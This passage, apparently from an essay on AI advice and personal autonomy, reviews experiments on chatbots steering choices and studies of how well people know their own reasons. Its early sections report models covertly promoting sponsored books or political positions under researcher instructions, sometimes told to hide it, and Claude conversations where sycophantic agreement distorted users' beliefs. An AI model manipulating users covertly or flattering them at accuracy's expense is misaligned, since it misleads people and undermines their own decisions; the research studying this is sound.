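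Williams-Ceci's team also warned some participants about the bias before they wrote, and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift. Warnings may work better when people know that they are in an argument. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of economic views that most economists reject. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed, which made it less persuasive.

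In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested purchasing advice by asking 2,012 regular eBook readers to choose a book. The researchers had labelled a random fifth of the books as sponsored in their own records. Of the people who used a search page with sponsored books at the top, 22.4 per cent chose a sponsored book, roughly what chance would produce. Others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models of early 2026. When the researchers instructed the model to promote the sponsored books, 61.2 per cent chose one, and fewer than a quarter of this group noticed any bias.

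Showing a "Sponsored" label and warning people in advance reduced the figure only to 55.5 per cent, a drop that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers told the model to hide what it was doing, 40.7 per cent still chose a sponsored book, and only 14.6 per cent noticed any bias. The models seldom made false claims. They mostly praised the sponsored books and described the others flatly or with caveats, so a reader who checked every statement about the recommended book might have found nothing wrong.

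The end of this experiment comes close to Christman's test. Participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and they could change their minds once the researchers had explained the manipulation. In the groups that the chatbot had tried to persuade, the share keeping the book then fell by about five percentage points. Since only about a third had kept it initially, roughly one in seven of those who had kept it rejected the choice when they learned how they had come to make it, and the rest stood by it. But choosing the wrong novel matters little, and people might react differently to learning that someone had steered them into a career.

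In all these experiments, the researchers had set up the system to favour one side. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, also tested models that had not been instructed to do so. They asked 1,523 Americans about gun control, immigration, policing and taxes, in most cases after a three-minute conversation with a chatbot. Models with hidden instructions to argue for one side moved people's answers towards that side by 10.6 percentage points more than models without them. The uninstructed models had no detectable effect, and the experiment could rule out the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

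That is reassuring about ordinary political conversations, but less so about the nurse's case. The experiment measured movement towards the model's position, so it was not designed to detect a chatbot strengthening a view the user already holds. Models often agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy, which is called sycophancy. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites evidence that AI advice is more sycophantic than human advice, and that people report following it on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. It also cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications. So people do look at the reasons, but the nurse's page of considerations would probably have looked sound.

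Much of the opacity in these experiments was secrecy, since the researchers knew which instruction had produced the bias and could have explained it in a sentence. In the writing and shopping experiments, most of the influence remained even when they told people about the bias. Someone can know why a chatbot is recommending a book and still find the recommendation persuasive. So removing opacity may be necessary to protect a user's autonomy, but not sufficient.

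### Disempowerment in real conversations

Experiments with deliberately biased systems cannot show how often ordinary use goes wrong. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for problems in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her values, or her actions do not fit those values. They could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, a conversation scored highly if the chatbot confirmed a delusion, or if the user left moral judgements or important personal decisions to it.

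One AI model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable model rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". Over 95 per cent of the second model's ratings were within one level of those given by people. This is a loose standard with only four levels, since it counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

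The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had occurred. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators as a result. In another 0.018 per cent, users had acted in ways that did not fit their values. Some regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements, but they could confirm one only if the user recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation. The method is therefore least able to detect the unnoticed changes in values that most worry Buijsman and colleagues.

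Claude usually distorted users' beliefs by endorsing what they already thought, and much less often by inventing something. Users also tended to ask for what they got, for example by asking whether they were in the wrong or what to say to a partner. In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue that this kind of harm comes from a sequence of exchanges, each of which may look harmless. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. Such conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though Sharma and colleagues could not establish why.

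### Deferring to doctors and experts

Letting someone else answer a question does not by itself make a person less autonomous, as Sharma and colleagues accept. This supports a strong reply to the worry that relying on opaque systems undermines users' autonomy. Autonomous people constantly follow advice from doctors, lawyers and engineers whose reasoning they could not follow. If that is compatible with autonomy, relying on an opaque system should be too.

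The philosopher John Hardwig defended reliance on experts in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He argued that someone can have good reason to believe a claim without having the evidence for it, if she has good reason to think an expert has it. Experts also rely on each other in this way. Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, whose result depended on more kinds of expertise than any one of them had. A person who insisted on working everything out for herself would end up with worse beliefs, so it is sometimes rational to refuse to work things out for oneself.

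Raz gave a similar account of authority in *The Morality of Freedom*. An authority is legitimate for someone if she is likely to act better on the reasons that apply to her by following its directives than by weighing those reasons herself. Linda Zagzebski extended this to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). On her view, I can defer because I conscientiously judge for myself that I am more likely to reach the truth that way, and in deferring for that reason I govern myself.

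Alex John London applied the point to medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without fully understanding its effects. Medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so London thinks careful testing is a better guide than a plausible explanation. If patients can make an autonomous choice to take lithium, he sees no reason to demand that a diagnostic program be explainable when trials have shown it to be accurate.

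These arguments show that relying on something opaque does not always reduce a person's autonomy, but they do not justify relying on just anything. Hardwig requires good reasons for trusting the expert, and Raz requires that the authority's directives reflect reasons that apply to the person following them. London wanted regulators to restrict AI systems to the specific tasks they had been tested on, which would exclude a chatbot that gives advice on any subject.

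A patient who cannot follow her doctor's reasoning can still decide whether to trust him. She can consider how well his patients and treatments have done, get a second opinion, ask what he stands to gain, and go elsewhere. These checks keep her deference under her own control, and a chatbot user has some of them much more than others.

### What a chatbot user has to go on

For some tasks, users can build their own record of how reliable a system is. A programmer soon finds out whether an assistant's code runs. But a nurse who leaves the ward to retrain on an assistant's advice will not know for years whether it was the right choice, and even then he will not know how he would have fared had he stayed. He might rely on published test scores, but good scores do not guarantee good advice. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of models trained to sound warmer. These models made errors 10 to 30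 percentage points more often than the originals, including giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on standard tests.

His own satisfaction is an even worse guide, because users approve of conversations with more potential for disempowerment. A record can also go out of date. *Playing with the dials of belief* points out that outsiders know little about how providers choose their assistants' settings or how often they change them. Lithium doesn't change from year to year, but the chatbot that advised the nurse well last spring may behave differently now.

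The nurse can check the chatbot's advice independently by looking up the entry requirements for accountancy, comparing salaries and talking to an accountant. Asking another chatbot is a weaker check because, as Bengio and colleagues note, separately developed models may share the same faults. He would also find it hard to tell whether the first chatbot left something out or gave nursing too little attention, as the shopping models did with the books they were not promoting.

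People also have to make the effort to correct an AI system's mistakes. In an experiment with 2,784 people that Bengio and colleagues describe, participants were less likely to do so when it took extra work. Buijsman and colleagues therefore want designers to build checks into how people use AI, such as warnings when a case is unlike the training data. They admit that such warnings still need testing. Another of their examples was tested in a breast-screening trial, in which a radiologist and an AI system examined the same scans separately and either could refer a patient for further tests. Together they found more cancers than the usual pair of radiologists, and the radiologist kept practising her skills.

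Doctors have their own interests, and they control a patient's access to medicines and much of what she understands about her illness. Sharma and colleagues say that this gives doctors the potential to disempower her, which is one reason medicine has ethical training and a duty to act in the patient's interest. The nurse knows that a company wants him to keep using its chatbot, but he doesn't know whether that affected the answer he received, and he can't easily tell whether anyone has paid for a recommendation. Salvi and colleagues report that major companies are already experimenting with sponsored content in AI conversations.

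Users may not think to question an opaque system's advice. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites a finding that people see chatbots as less biased than human sources and less intent on persuading them, and so resist unwelcome views less. This can be useful, since early signs suggest it makes people less hostile to people they disagree with. It also means users may be least suspicious of a source whose interests they know least about.

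**Freedom to leave.** The nurse has more freedom than many patients, because he can stop using the chatbot at any moment without offending anyone or joining another waiting list. Some professionals have less. Buijsman and colleagues describe NarxCare, an American system that estimates whether a patient is addicted to opioids. Doctors who prescribe more than it advises risk being labelled overprescribers and losing their licences, even when they know that the patient bought the suspicious painkillers for a pet.

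Private users can also lose some of their freedom. Someone who has stopped making decisions unaided may find it hard to start again, and Sharma and colleagues found people who consulted Claude before almost everything they did. Such cases are rare, and most users can leave whenever they like, but they need a reason to think they should. Sycophantic advice or influence they haven't noticed won't give them one.

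The nurse can therefore defer to the chatbot quite safely on facts he can check, such as how long the training takes, but he has much weaker grounds for deferring to it on whether to change careers. The answer depends partly on how much he values regular hours, his patients and his present colleagues, so no record of other people's careers can settle it. Raz recognised that in some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. A chatbot could still help by asking the nurse what he would miss about the ward, a kind of help that Sharma and colleagues do not count as disempowering.

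## How accurately people report their own reasoning

If the nurse had asked an older colleague whether to retrain, he could have asked why she said yes. Her answer would help him only if she knew what had led her to that advice. The equal opacity argument assumes that people often don't know this about their own advice. Many psychologists have thought the same, largely because of a paper that two University of Michigan researchers published in 1977.

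### Stockings and detergents

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed earlier research and reported some small experiments of their own. In one, interviewers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned the position of the stockings when explaining their choice, and when the interviewers asked directly whether it could have mattered, almost everyone denied it.

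In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which the researchers had chosen to bring a particular answer to mind later. For example, they expected students who had learned "ocean-moon" to be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. These pairs doubled the frequency of such answers, from 10 to 20 per cent on average. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned the pairs when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

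People also said they had been influenced by things that had made no difference. Students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Cutting the description had no detectable effect on how moving they found the extract, but 86 per cent of those who had read the description said that it had increased the impact.

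Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually explain themselves by judging how plausible it is that a given factor would have a given effect, rather than by remembering what went on in their minds. They base these judgments on theories about causes that they mostly share with the people around them. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests may only have asked himself why people enjoy parties and checked that nobody he strongly disliked was there.

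On this theory, people's reports tend to be accurate when the real influences are noticeable and are plausible causes of the result. But Nisbett and Wilson argued that even accurate reports do not come from introspection. A driver who says she stopped because the light changed is probably right, but a passenger could infer the same explanation and would probably be right too. Introspection requires a report to be both faithful and grounded. A self-report is grounded if the process it describes caused the report, so that it is not true merely by coincidence or because of an inference that an outsider could also make.

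Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this idea by comparing people's reports with outsiders' guesses. Women read a long file about a woman applying for a job as a crisis counsellor. The files varied in five ways, such as whether the applicant had superb academic credentials or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers judged how intelligent, likeable, sympathetic and flexible she was, then said how much each factor had influenced each judgement. Other people, who never saw a file, guessed how such factors would influence their own judgements.

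For intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the real effects, and the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. For the other three judgements, the readers' correlations ranged from -0.31 to 0.14, and the outsiders did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson took this as strong evidence that both groups were applying the same theories. They proposed that a correct report should count as a sign of awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

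However, each reader saw only one version of the file, so the researchers could measure the factors' effects only by comparing groups. If a woman said the spilled coffee had put her off, they could not tell whether she was right. Each correlation was also based on only five factors. Critics soon objected that several of these experiments used inappropriate statistical tests, and a reanalysis of the job-applicant data found evidence that the readers had some access to their own thinking.

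Similar doubts apply to the stocking study. Some people would have chosen the right-hand pair even if position had no effect, so their denials that it influenced them may have been true. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that people may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, or may have been right that something else mattered more. They had also looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They accepted that people might do better if told in advance to watch their thinking.

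*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking experiment does not test introspection. A shopper who introspects attends to the act of deciding, for instance to comparing two fabrics and finding one softer. She could work out what caused that result only by reasoning about it, not by introspecting. This may be a sound defense of introspection, but it does not help anyone who relies on the report. The rejected applicant wants to know what caused the decision, but a member of Vaassen's biased committee could describe exactly how he compared two sets of references and still miss the effect of the candidate's name.

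### Defending a choice one did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked for their reasons. On three of the fifteen trials, he used a conjuring trick with a hidden second card to hand them the face they had rejected, and asked them to explain that choice.

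Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time. The researchers interviewed them afterwards with increasingly pointed questions, but even counting doubtful claims, participants noticed no more than 26 per cent of the swaps. People noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the faces were less similar. Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84 per cent said they would have noticed such a swap. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

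Most participants readily explained a choice they had not made. Some cited features that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. These explanations must be confabulations, since the feature cannot have been a reason for the original choice. Others described the face they had actually chosen, for example mentioning a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman. Independent raters compared explanations of swapped and ordinary choices and found no difference in how emotional, detailed or confident they were.

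Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that confabulation is the norm and that truthful reports are what needs explaining. Their evidence doesn't establish this. After a swap, the participant can't give a true reason for choosing the face in her hand, because she never chose it, but after an ordinary choice she may have a true reason to report. Still, the similarity between the two kinds of explanation is a problem for the listener. The nurse could not tell from his colleague's confidence or detail whether she was giving her real reasons.

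Choice blindness experiments may also count some participants as having missed the swap when they noticed it and kept quiet. When researchers later repeated the procedure and recorded people's pupils, the pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not the person reported anything. The researchers suggested that people were reluctant to speak up, but pupils may also widen from surprise that the person isn't aware of. According to *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, earlier work found that many people still missed the changes when researchers took attention, engagement and social effects into account.

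Poor memory is another possible explanation. *This is the person you selected* (2014) describes a police-style line-up experiment in which witnesses who had identified the right person were more likely to realise later that someone had switched their choice. If people miss the swap because they barely remember a stranger's face, the experiment is weak evidence about whether they know their own reasons. Someone who compared two faces for a few seconds may well forget which one she picked, though she would remember a choice between two jobs.

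The trick also works on choices other than faces. In later experiments, supermarket shoppers failed to notice when researchers swapped the jam they had tasted or the tea they had smelled. Other participants argued for the opposite of the answers they had given on current moral controversies. The method also shifted people's voting intentions a week before a national election.

### When people keep to the swapped choice

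A false explanation can also affect what the person does next. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) repeated the card trick with 40 people, then asked them to choose between the same faces again without any swaps. Participants chose the same face again 93.3 per cent of the time after an ordinary trial, but returned to their original choice only 56.6 per cent of the time after a swapped one. When they had not noticed the swap, they returned to it 43.8 per cent of the time, so in more than half of these cases they chose the face they had first rejected.

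The last figure is hard to interpret, because people with weak preferences may be more likely both to miss a swap and to change their minds. Weak preferences cannot explain the fall from 93.3 to 56.6 per cent, because the researchers chose at random which choices to reverse, and the lower figure includes the swaps that people noticed. At the end, participants also rated each face separately. They gave the faces they had originally rejected an average of 5.2 out of ten if the researchers had swapped them in, and 4.6 if not. This is also some evidence that participants were not just being polite, because they had no obvious reason to keep pretending when they saw the faces again one by one in random order.

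The effect could matter a great deal in court. The Psychonomic Society's *Mistaking a murderer* describes an experiment in which people picked a thief from a line-up and were later shown a different person as their choice. When they looked at the line-up again, over half of those who had missed the switch changed their identification, mostly to the person they had wrongly been shown. Only 13 per cent of those who had noticed the switch changed theirs. Thomas Strandberg and others reported lasting changes in political attitudes in a 2018 paper from Johansson and Hall's Choice Blindness Lab.

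These results may mean that the swap changes what people prefer without their realising it. On this reading, people who defend the new face are mistaken only about what they liked a minute ago, since they do now prefer it. An explanation that misdescribes one choice may therefore predict the next one quite well. For this reason, the philosopher Uwe Peters draws on these follow-ups when he compares human decision-makers with AI. If the nurse tells his friends that he is retraining for the regular hours, regular hours may come to matter more to him, even if they had little to do with his decision.

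### Comparing stated weights with actual choices

Nisbett and Wilson focused on influences they expected people to miss, and in the card trick, researchers ask people about a choice they never made. Neither method measures how well people understand an ordinary decision in which they weigh several things they care about. Morris, Carlson and colleagues tested this in five studies with 1,144 Americans, 723 who made choices and 421 who were observers (*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, 2025).

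Each chooser made 100 choices between two options. In two studies the options were imaginary homes to rent, and in a third they were real films. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size, the quality of its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Choosers in the film study had to watch the trailer of a film they had picked, so their choices had a small consequence. The researchers told everyone to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it.

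The researchers then worked out from the choices how much each attribute had counted. In the standard model of such decisions, a person gives each attribute a weight, multiplies it by the option's score on that attribute, and adds up the results:

value = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + … + (weight 9 × score 9)

She then tends to choose the option with the higher value. Someone who cares a lot about size and a little about the kitchen might have a weight of 0.75 for size, 0.20 for the kitchen and a negative weight for traffic. A computer can search for the set of weights that best fits her 100 choices. For each person, Morris and colleagues calculated the correlation between these fitted weights and the weights the person reported.

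People do not always do the full calculation, which takes into account how much they care about each attribute and how much the options differ on it. Some decide on a single attribute. Others count everything they care about equally, or look only at which option is better on each attribute and ignore by how much. Morris and colleagues fitted six methods to participants' choices, made up of the full calculation and combinations of these shortcuts, and asked participants which shortcuts they had used. Only 40 per cent used the full calculation. Earlier research assumed that everyone did, so it may have misjudged how much people knew about their choices.

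| Choices | Reported and fitted weights: mean correlation | The same, without people who used only one attribute | Named their whole method correctly | Observers' mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same choices for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 | 35% | 0.63 |
| Homes, different choices for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 | 36% | not tested |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 | 47% | 0.32 |

The correlations for the weights are high, especially for homes. About half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the results remained strong when those people were excluded. They also remained fairly strong when the researchers looked only at each person's three most important attributes (0.71 and 0.80 for homes, 0.42 for films). So people's accuracy didn't come only from knowing which attributes they had ignored.

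Participants knew less about their method. Between 35 and 47 per cent identified it correctly, much better than the roughly one in six expected from guessing, but most still got some part of it wrong. A participant might know that size mattered most to her without knowing whether she had considered how much bigger one home was or only which was bigger.

Before seeing the results, 147 decision scientists predicted how accurately people would report their reasoning about the homes. They underestimated how well people know what they care about, expecting an average correlation of 0.44 for the weights. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more. Senior academics were the furthest off, with an average prediction of 0.32. The experts also predicted that 36 per cent of participants would correctly name their whole method of deciding, which was almost exactly right.

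The observers provided the test that Nisbett and Wilson had asked for. Each observer saw all the choices one participant had made and tried to work out the weights and method behind them. The researchers paid only the observers for accuracy, but the choosers were still clearly more accurate. For homes, the choosers' reports explained twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights as the observers' did, and for films, five times as much. The choosers were also more likely to name the whole method correctly.

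This is good evidence that people have some knowledge of their choices that an outsider lacks, but some of that knowledge may not come from introspection. A woman who knows from previous moves that she hates small homes might infer that size mattered to her again. Such inference is less likely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate about themselves, and observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in background. Morris and colleagues say a stronger test would be to change how people choose in a way they could not predict, then see whether they can report the change. Researchers have since given language models a test of this kind.

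Participants' accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. The researchers looked for traits that might explain the differences, including reasoning ability, attention and people's ratings of their own self-insight, but none reliably predicted accuracy. So the nurse would learn little from his colleague's assurance that she understands her own reasoning, even though she may well be right.

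*Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) criticizes older experiments for requiring more than 100 decisions, which might have affected their results. Such long tasks tire people and probably push them towards relying on one attribute, which they might not do in real life. Cash and Oppenheimer asked for only 14 choices among sets of three homes, and used a technique from market research to estimate how much weight each person gave each attribute. On some measures, people who knew their own weights better were also happier with their choices. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that knowing one's own priorities helps a person to act on them. Cash and Oppenheimer give the example of a car buyer who tells the salesman that she wants to drive off-road when she really cares about fuel costs.

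### Which reasons people know

The results with homes and stockings are compatible because the studies asked about different kinds of influence. Morris and colleagues asked about attributes that were visible in a table and that anyone might sensibly care about, while Nisbett and Wilson asked about influences like an item's position. Morris and colleagues shuffled the order of the options so that position could not distort the weights. A participant could therefore have reported her weights perfectly and still slightly preferred whichever home was on the left, and neither the model nor the questions would have detected it.

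People can be partly aware of such influences too. In *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?* (Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues, 2025), 727 people completed tasks that each induced one of 11 well-known biases, then said whether and how it had affected them. The biases included the anchoring effect, in which an arbitrary number pulls people's estimates towards it, and the halo effect, in which a good or bad general impression affects judgements of particular qualities. Across the tasks, people's reports correlated with the actual effects at between 0.3 and 0.45, and many individuals were almost perfectly accurate.

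This much awareness is inconsistent with people being simply blind to their biases, but they were much less aware of them than of their reasons for choosing a home. A correlation of 0.45 means that people's reports account for only about a fifth of the variation in how strongly the biases affected them. Asking about each bias may also have made people more aware of it, because a person who hears that a number could have influenced her has a reason to consider it. But a prompt isn't always enough, since the shoppers denied the effect of position even when an interviewer suggested it.

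Together, the experiments suggest that people report most accurately on considerations that they deliberately compared, had in front of them and would accept as reasons. They are less accurate about how they combined those considerations, and least accurate about influences that seem irrelevant or embarrassing and about the effect of one impression on another. In another experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, students watched a teacher with a foreign accent behave either warmly or coldly. His coldness made those who saw the cold version dislike his accent, appearance and mannerisms more, but they said that these had made them dislike him.

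Delay probably makes people's reports of their reasoning less accurate. Nisbett and Wilson expected reports to become more stereotyped as people forget the information they had when they decided. Morris and colleagues questioned participants straight after their choices, so their study did not test the effect of delay. A manager who explains a rejection three months later has more opportunity to fill gaps in memory with common reasons for rejecting people.

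Sentencing a defendant is very different from choosing between rented homes. A judge's file doesn't reduce the case to nine scores, she decides each case once, and she writes her reasons for readers who may overturn her decision. Morris and colleagues accept that less explicit influences may be harder to report, and that people may be motivated to remain ignorant of their social biases or may know about them and not want to say so. A judge could know quite accurately how much weight she gives to previous convictions while being unaware that a defendant's manner affected how remorseful she thought he was. Her written reasons would then correctly describe how she weighed the case but omit the effect of his manner on her judgment.

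Some medical decisions are closer to the experiment. A doctor who makes many similar prescribing decisions by working through a list of risk factors can probably say which ones count most with her. A doctor who recognises a rash at a glance may be less able to explain her judgement. Nisbett and Wilson point out that people who have just recalled their mother's maiden name can say nothing about how they did it except that it came to them. If recognising a rash is similar, the doctor's explanation may be a reconstruction from textbooks, though it could still be correct.

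Expertise does not guarantee self-knowledge either. Forensic experts, for example, tend to see bias as a problem among their colleagues and much less in their own work. Nobody in the stocking or home experiments was making a professional decision, so the results do not establish how accurately judges or doctors report their reasons, or justify dismissing or accepting a judge's explanation.

If the committee agreed its criteria beforehand and scored each candidate on them, its members can probably tell the rejected applicant fairly accurately that experience counted for more than references. Their assurance that her name made no difference is much less reliable, because it may have influenced them without their noticing. To check, someone would have to compare how the committee treats similar applications under different names.

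## Whether autonomy requires knowing one's own reasons

Nobody concludes from the stocking experiment that shoppers are not running their own lives. People who miss an influence on one choice still choose their careers and friends, and others hold them to those choices. The deeper form of the equal opacity argument starts from this fact. It is a reductio, an argument that refutes a claim by drawing an unacceptable conclusion from it:

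1. Suppose that a person is autonomous only if she has access to the real causes of her judgements.
2. People often lack this access, and they usually cannot tell when they lack it.
3. In that case, hardly anyone is autonomous.
4. But most adults are autonomous.
5. So autonomy does not require access to the real causes of one's judgements.
6. So an AI system does not threaten a user's autonomy merely by hiding the causes of its advice.

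The experiments only partly support the second premise, since people know a good deal about the considerations they deliberately weigh. In *Précis of Talking to Our Selves*, Doris (2018) raises a sceptical problem that does not depend on how often people are wrong about themselves. Being listed first on a ballot can gain a candidate several percentage points, yet hardly any voter would consider that a reason to vote for the candidate. Doris calls such a cause a defeater, meaning one that the person would not accept as a reason for her action if she knew about it. We cannot tell which voters the ballot order swayed. If we may praise or blame people only when we are confident that no defeater influenced them, we may seldom be entitled to do either. Each influence may be slight, but slight effects can matter and can add up. For example, taking aspirin regularly saves some lives, although its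 correlation with a lower risk of heart attack is only 0.02.

Doris writes about morally responsible agency, the kind that makes praise and blame appropriate. He explains it as self-direction, so his problem applies fairly well to autonomy. In a commentary on his work, Enoch Lambert and Daniel Dennett reply that odd influences cannot be as disruptive as the sceptic fears, since drivers predict each other's behaviour very well without asking which billboards the others have just passed.

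Even if the reductio succeeds as far as its fifth step, the sixth does not follow. A person can be healthy without knowing what is in her food, though some ingredients would still poison her. Similarly, people can be autonomous without knowing everything that moves them, though some hidden causes still undermine their autonomy. The autonomy argument also requires only some grasp of what bears heavily on a person's aims, which is much less than access to every cause.

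To see which hidden causes matter, suppose Marta and Owen each have one job offer from a large firm and one from a small firm. Both accept the small firm's offer and say it gives them more responsibility. In fact, Marta had taken a liking to the small firm's interviewer, an outside recruiter she will never work with, and would otherwise have chosen the large firm. Owen had asked a chatbot to compare his offers. It described the small firm warmly and the large one with caveats, and without that slant he too would have chosen the large firm. Neither noticed the influence.

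### Interpreting, deciding and understanding

Peter Carruthers argues in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011) that people know their own judgements and decisions only by interpretation. On his theory, they use the same mental faculty to understand themselves as to understand others. They have more evidence about themselves, including inner speech, mental images and bodily feelings, but they never observe a decision directly. The interpretation is so quick that it feels like direct knowledge. Part of his evidence is that people who confabulate don't sense that they are guessing.

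This theory can explain why the choosers in the housing study knew more about their choices than the observers did, since the choosers had more evidence. It also limits the reductio, because people's interpretations of their own decisions can be correct. The theory implies that nobody has direct access to their decisions, so nobody would be autonomous if autonomy required it. But many people would be autonomous much of the time if a roughly correct idea of their decisions were enough.

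Marta misinterpreted herself when she took the warmth she felt during the interview for enthusiasm about the job. Owen may have interpreted himself correctly, because the comparison did persuade him and he knows it did. His mistake was about the chatbot, and knowing his own mind better would not have corrected it.

Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), denies that people normally learn about their attitudes by observing themselves. Someone who wonders whether she believes it will rain thinks about the weather, and in answering the question she makes up her mind. Moran contrasts her with a patient in therapy who becomes convinced, on good evidence, that she feels betrayed by someone. When she considers whether that person betrayed her, she finds no reason to think so. She knows about her attitude much as she might know about a stranger's, and she cannot avow it on the basis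 of her own reasons. For Moran, then, self-government requires not only accurate information about one's own mind but also the ability to settle what one thinks by considering reasons.

On this view, Marta speaks with authority when she says that responsibility counts in favour of a job, because she can make that judgement and stand by it. She has no such authority about what tipped her decision last week, but she can compare the offers again and decide afresh. Owen can too, but if he relies on the chatbot's description of the two firms, he could reason perfectly and still end up at the small one. To check that description, he would have to read the contracts or talk to people who work there. The two cases differ only in degree, since Marta's liking may also have affected which facts she noticed and remembered.

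David Velleman connects agency more closely with self-understanding. In *Practical Reflection* (1989), he describes someone walking up Fifth Avenue who suddenly realises that he does not know what he is doing there, and stops. Velleman thinks people want to understand what they are doing, and that this desire inclines them to do what makes sense to them. In *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (1992), he imagines meeting an old friend to settle a small disagreement. His replies become sharper until the two part in anger. Later he realises that his own grievances, built up over weeks, had already led him to decide, without knowing it, to end the friendship. Velleman denies that he was fully the agent of the behaviour this decision caused.

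Marta's choice resembles this quarrel because her explanation of what she was doing was wrong. Owen does slightly better, since he can truthfully say he is taking the job because a comparison he trusted favoured it. Velleman's account requires Owen to understand himself but doesn't settle whether the advice deserved his trust.

So on these three accounts, Marta knows less about herself than Owen knows about himself. The reductio shows that people can govern themselves without knowing all the causes inside them, but Owen is ignorant of something outside him that supplied his evidence. The two cases are therefore less alike than the reductio suggests, and it cannot show on its own that the chatbot leaves Owen's autonomy intact.

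### Agency without accurate reflection

Doris avoids scepticism by denying that people must reflect accurately on why they act. In *Talking to Our Selves* (2015), he holds that people direct themselves when their behaviour expresses their values. He defines values as desires that move a person fairly reliably, that she allows to settle her plans, and that she would be willing to cite in defence of those plans. She need not know she has them. For example, a man who hurts someone out of cruelty, believing he is only being honest, is still acting on something that matters to him.

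False beliefs about oneself can even be useful. Doris cites research in which married people put their own chance of divorce at 10 per cent on average, and most commonly at zero, while scientific estimates often range from 40 to 60 per cent. A couple who overestimate their control over their marriage may make an effort that a more realistic couple would not, and that effort may save the marriage. Mark Alfano, one of Doris's commentators, worries that accurate computer predictions could take away this confidence and stop people from starting ambitious projects. If so, telling people more about themselves could sometimes reduce their ability to live as they want.

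Doris also thinks that people develop and express their values through conversation. They explain themselves to friends, colleagues or therapists, who may see things they have missed, such as how unhappy someone is in a supposed dream job. Over time a pattern emerges that shows what the person cares about, which a single act rarely does.

If Marta has looked for responsibility in every job and takes it on eagerly in this one, that is some evidence that her choice expressed a value. But her liking for the recruiter was decisive, and she would not accept it as a reason, so it is a defeater. Zina Ward and Edouard Machery, in another commentary on Doris, argue that a value and a defeater can both cause the same action. Someone may use reusable shopping bags partly because she cares about the environment and partly because she is an extrovert, though she would be unlikely to call her extroversion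 a reason.

Heidi Maibom objects that an action may fit a person's values without expressing them. Doris would look for a pattern to rule out coincidence. But people choose careers only a few times, so his account helps least with the kind of decision that matters most to the autonomy argument. Marta's later conduct doesn't settle the question either, because she might have sought just as much responsibility at the large firm.

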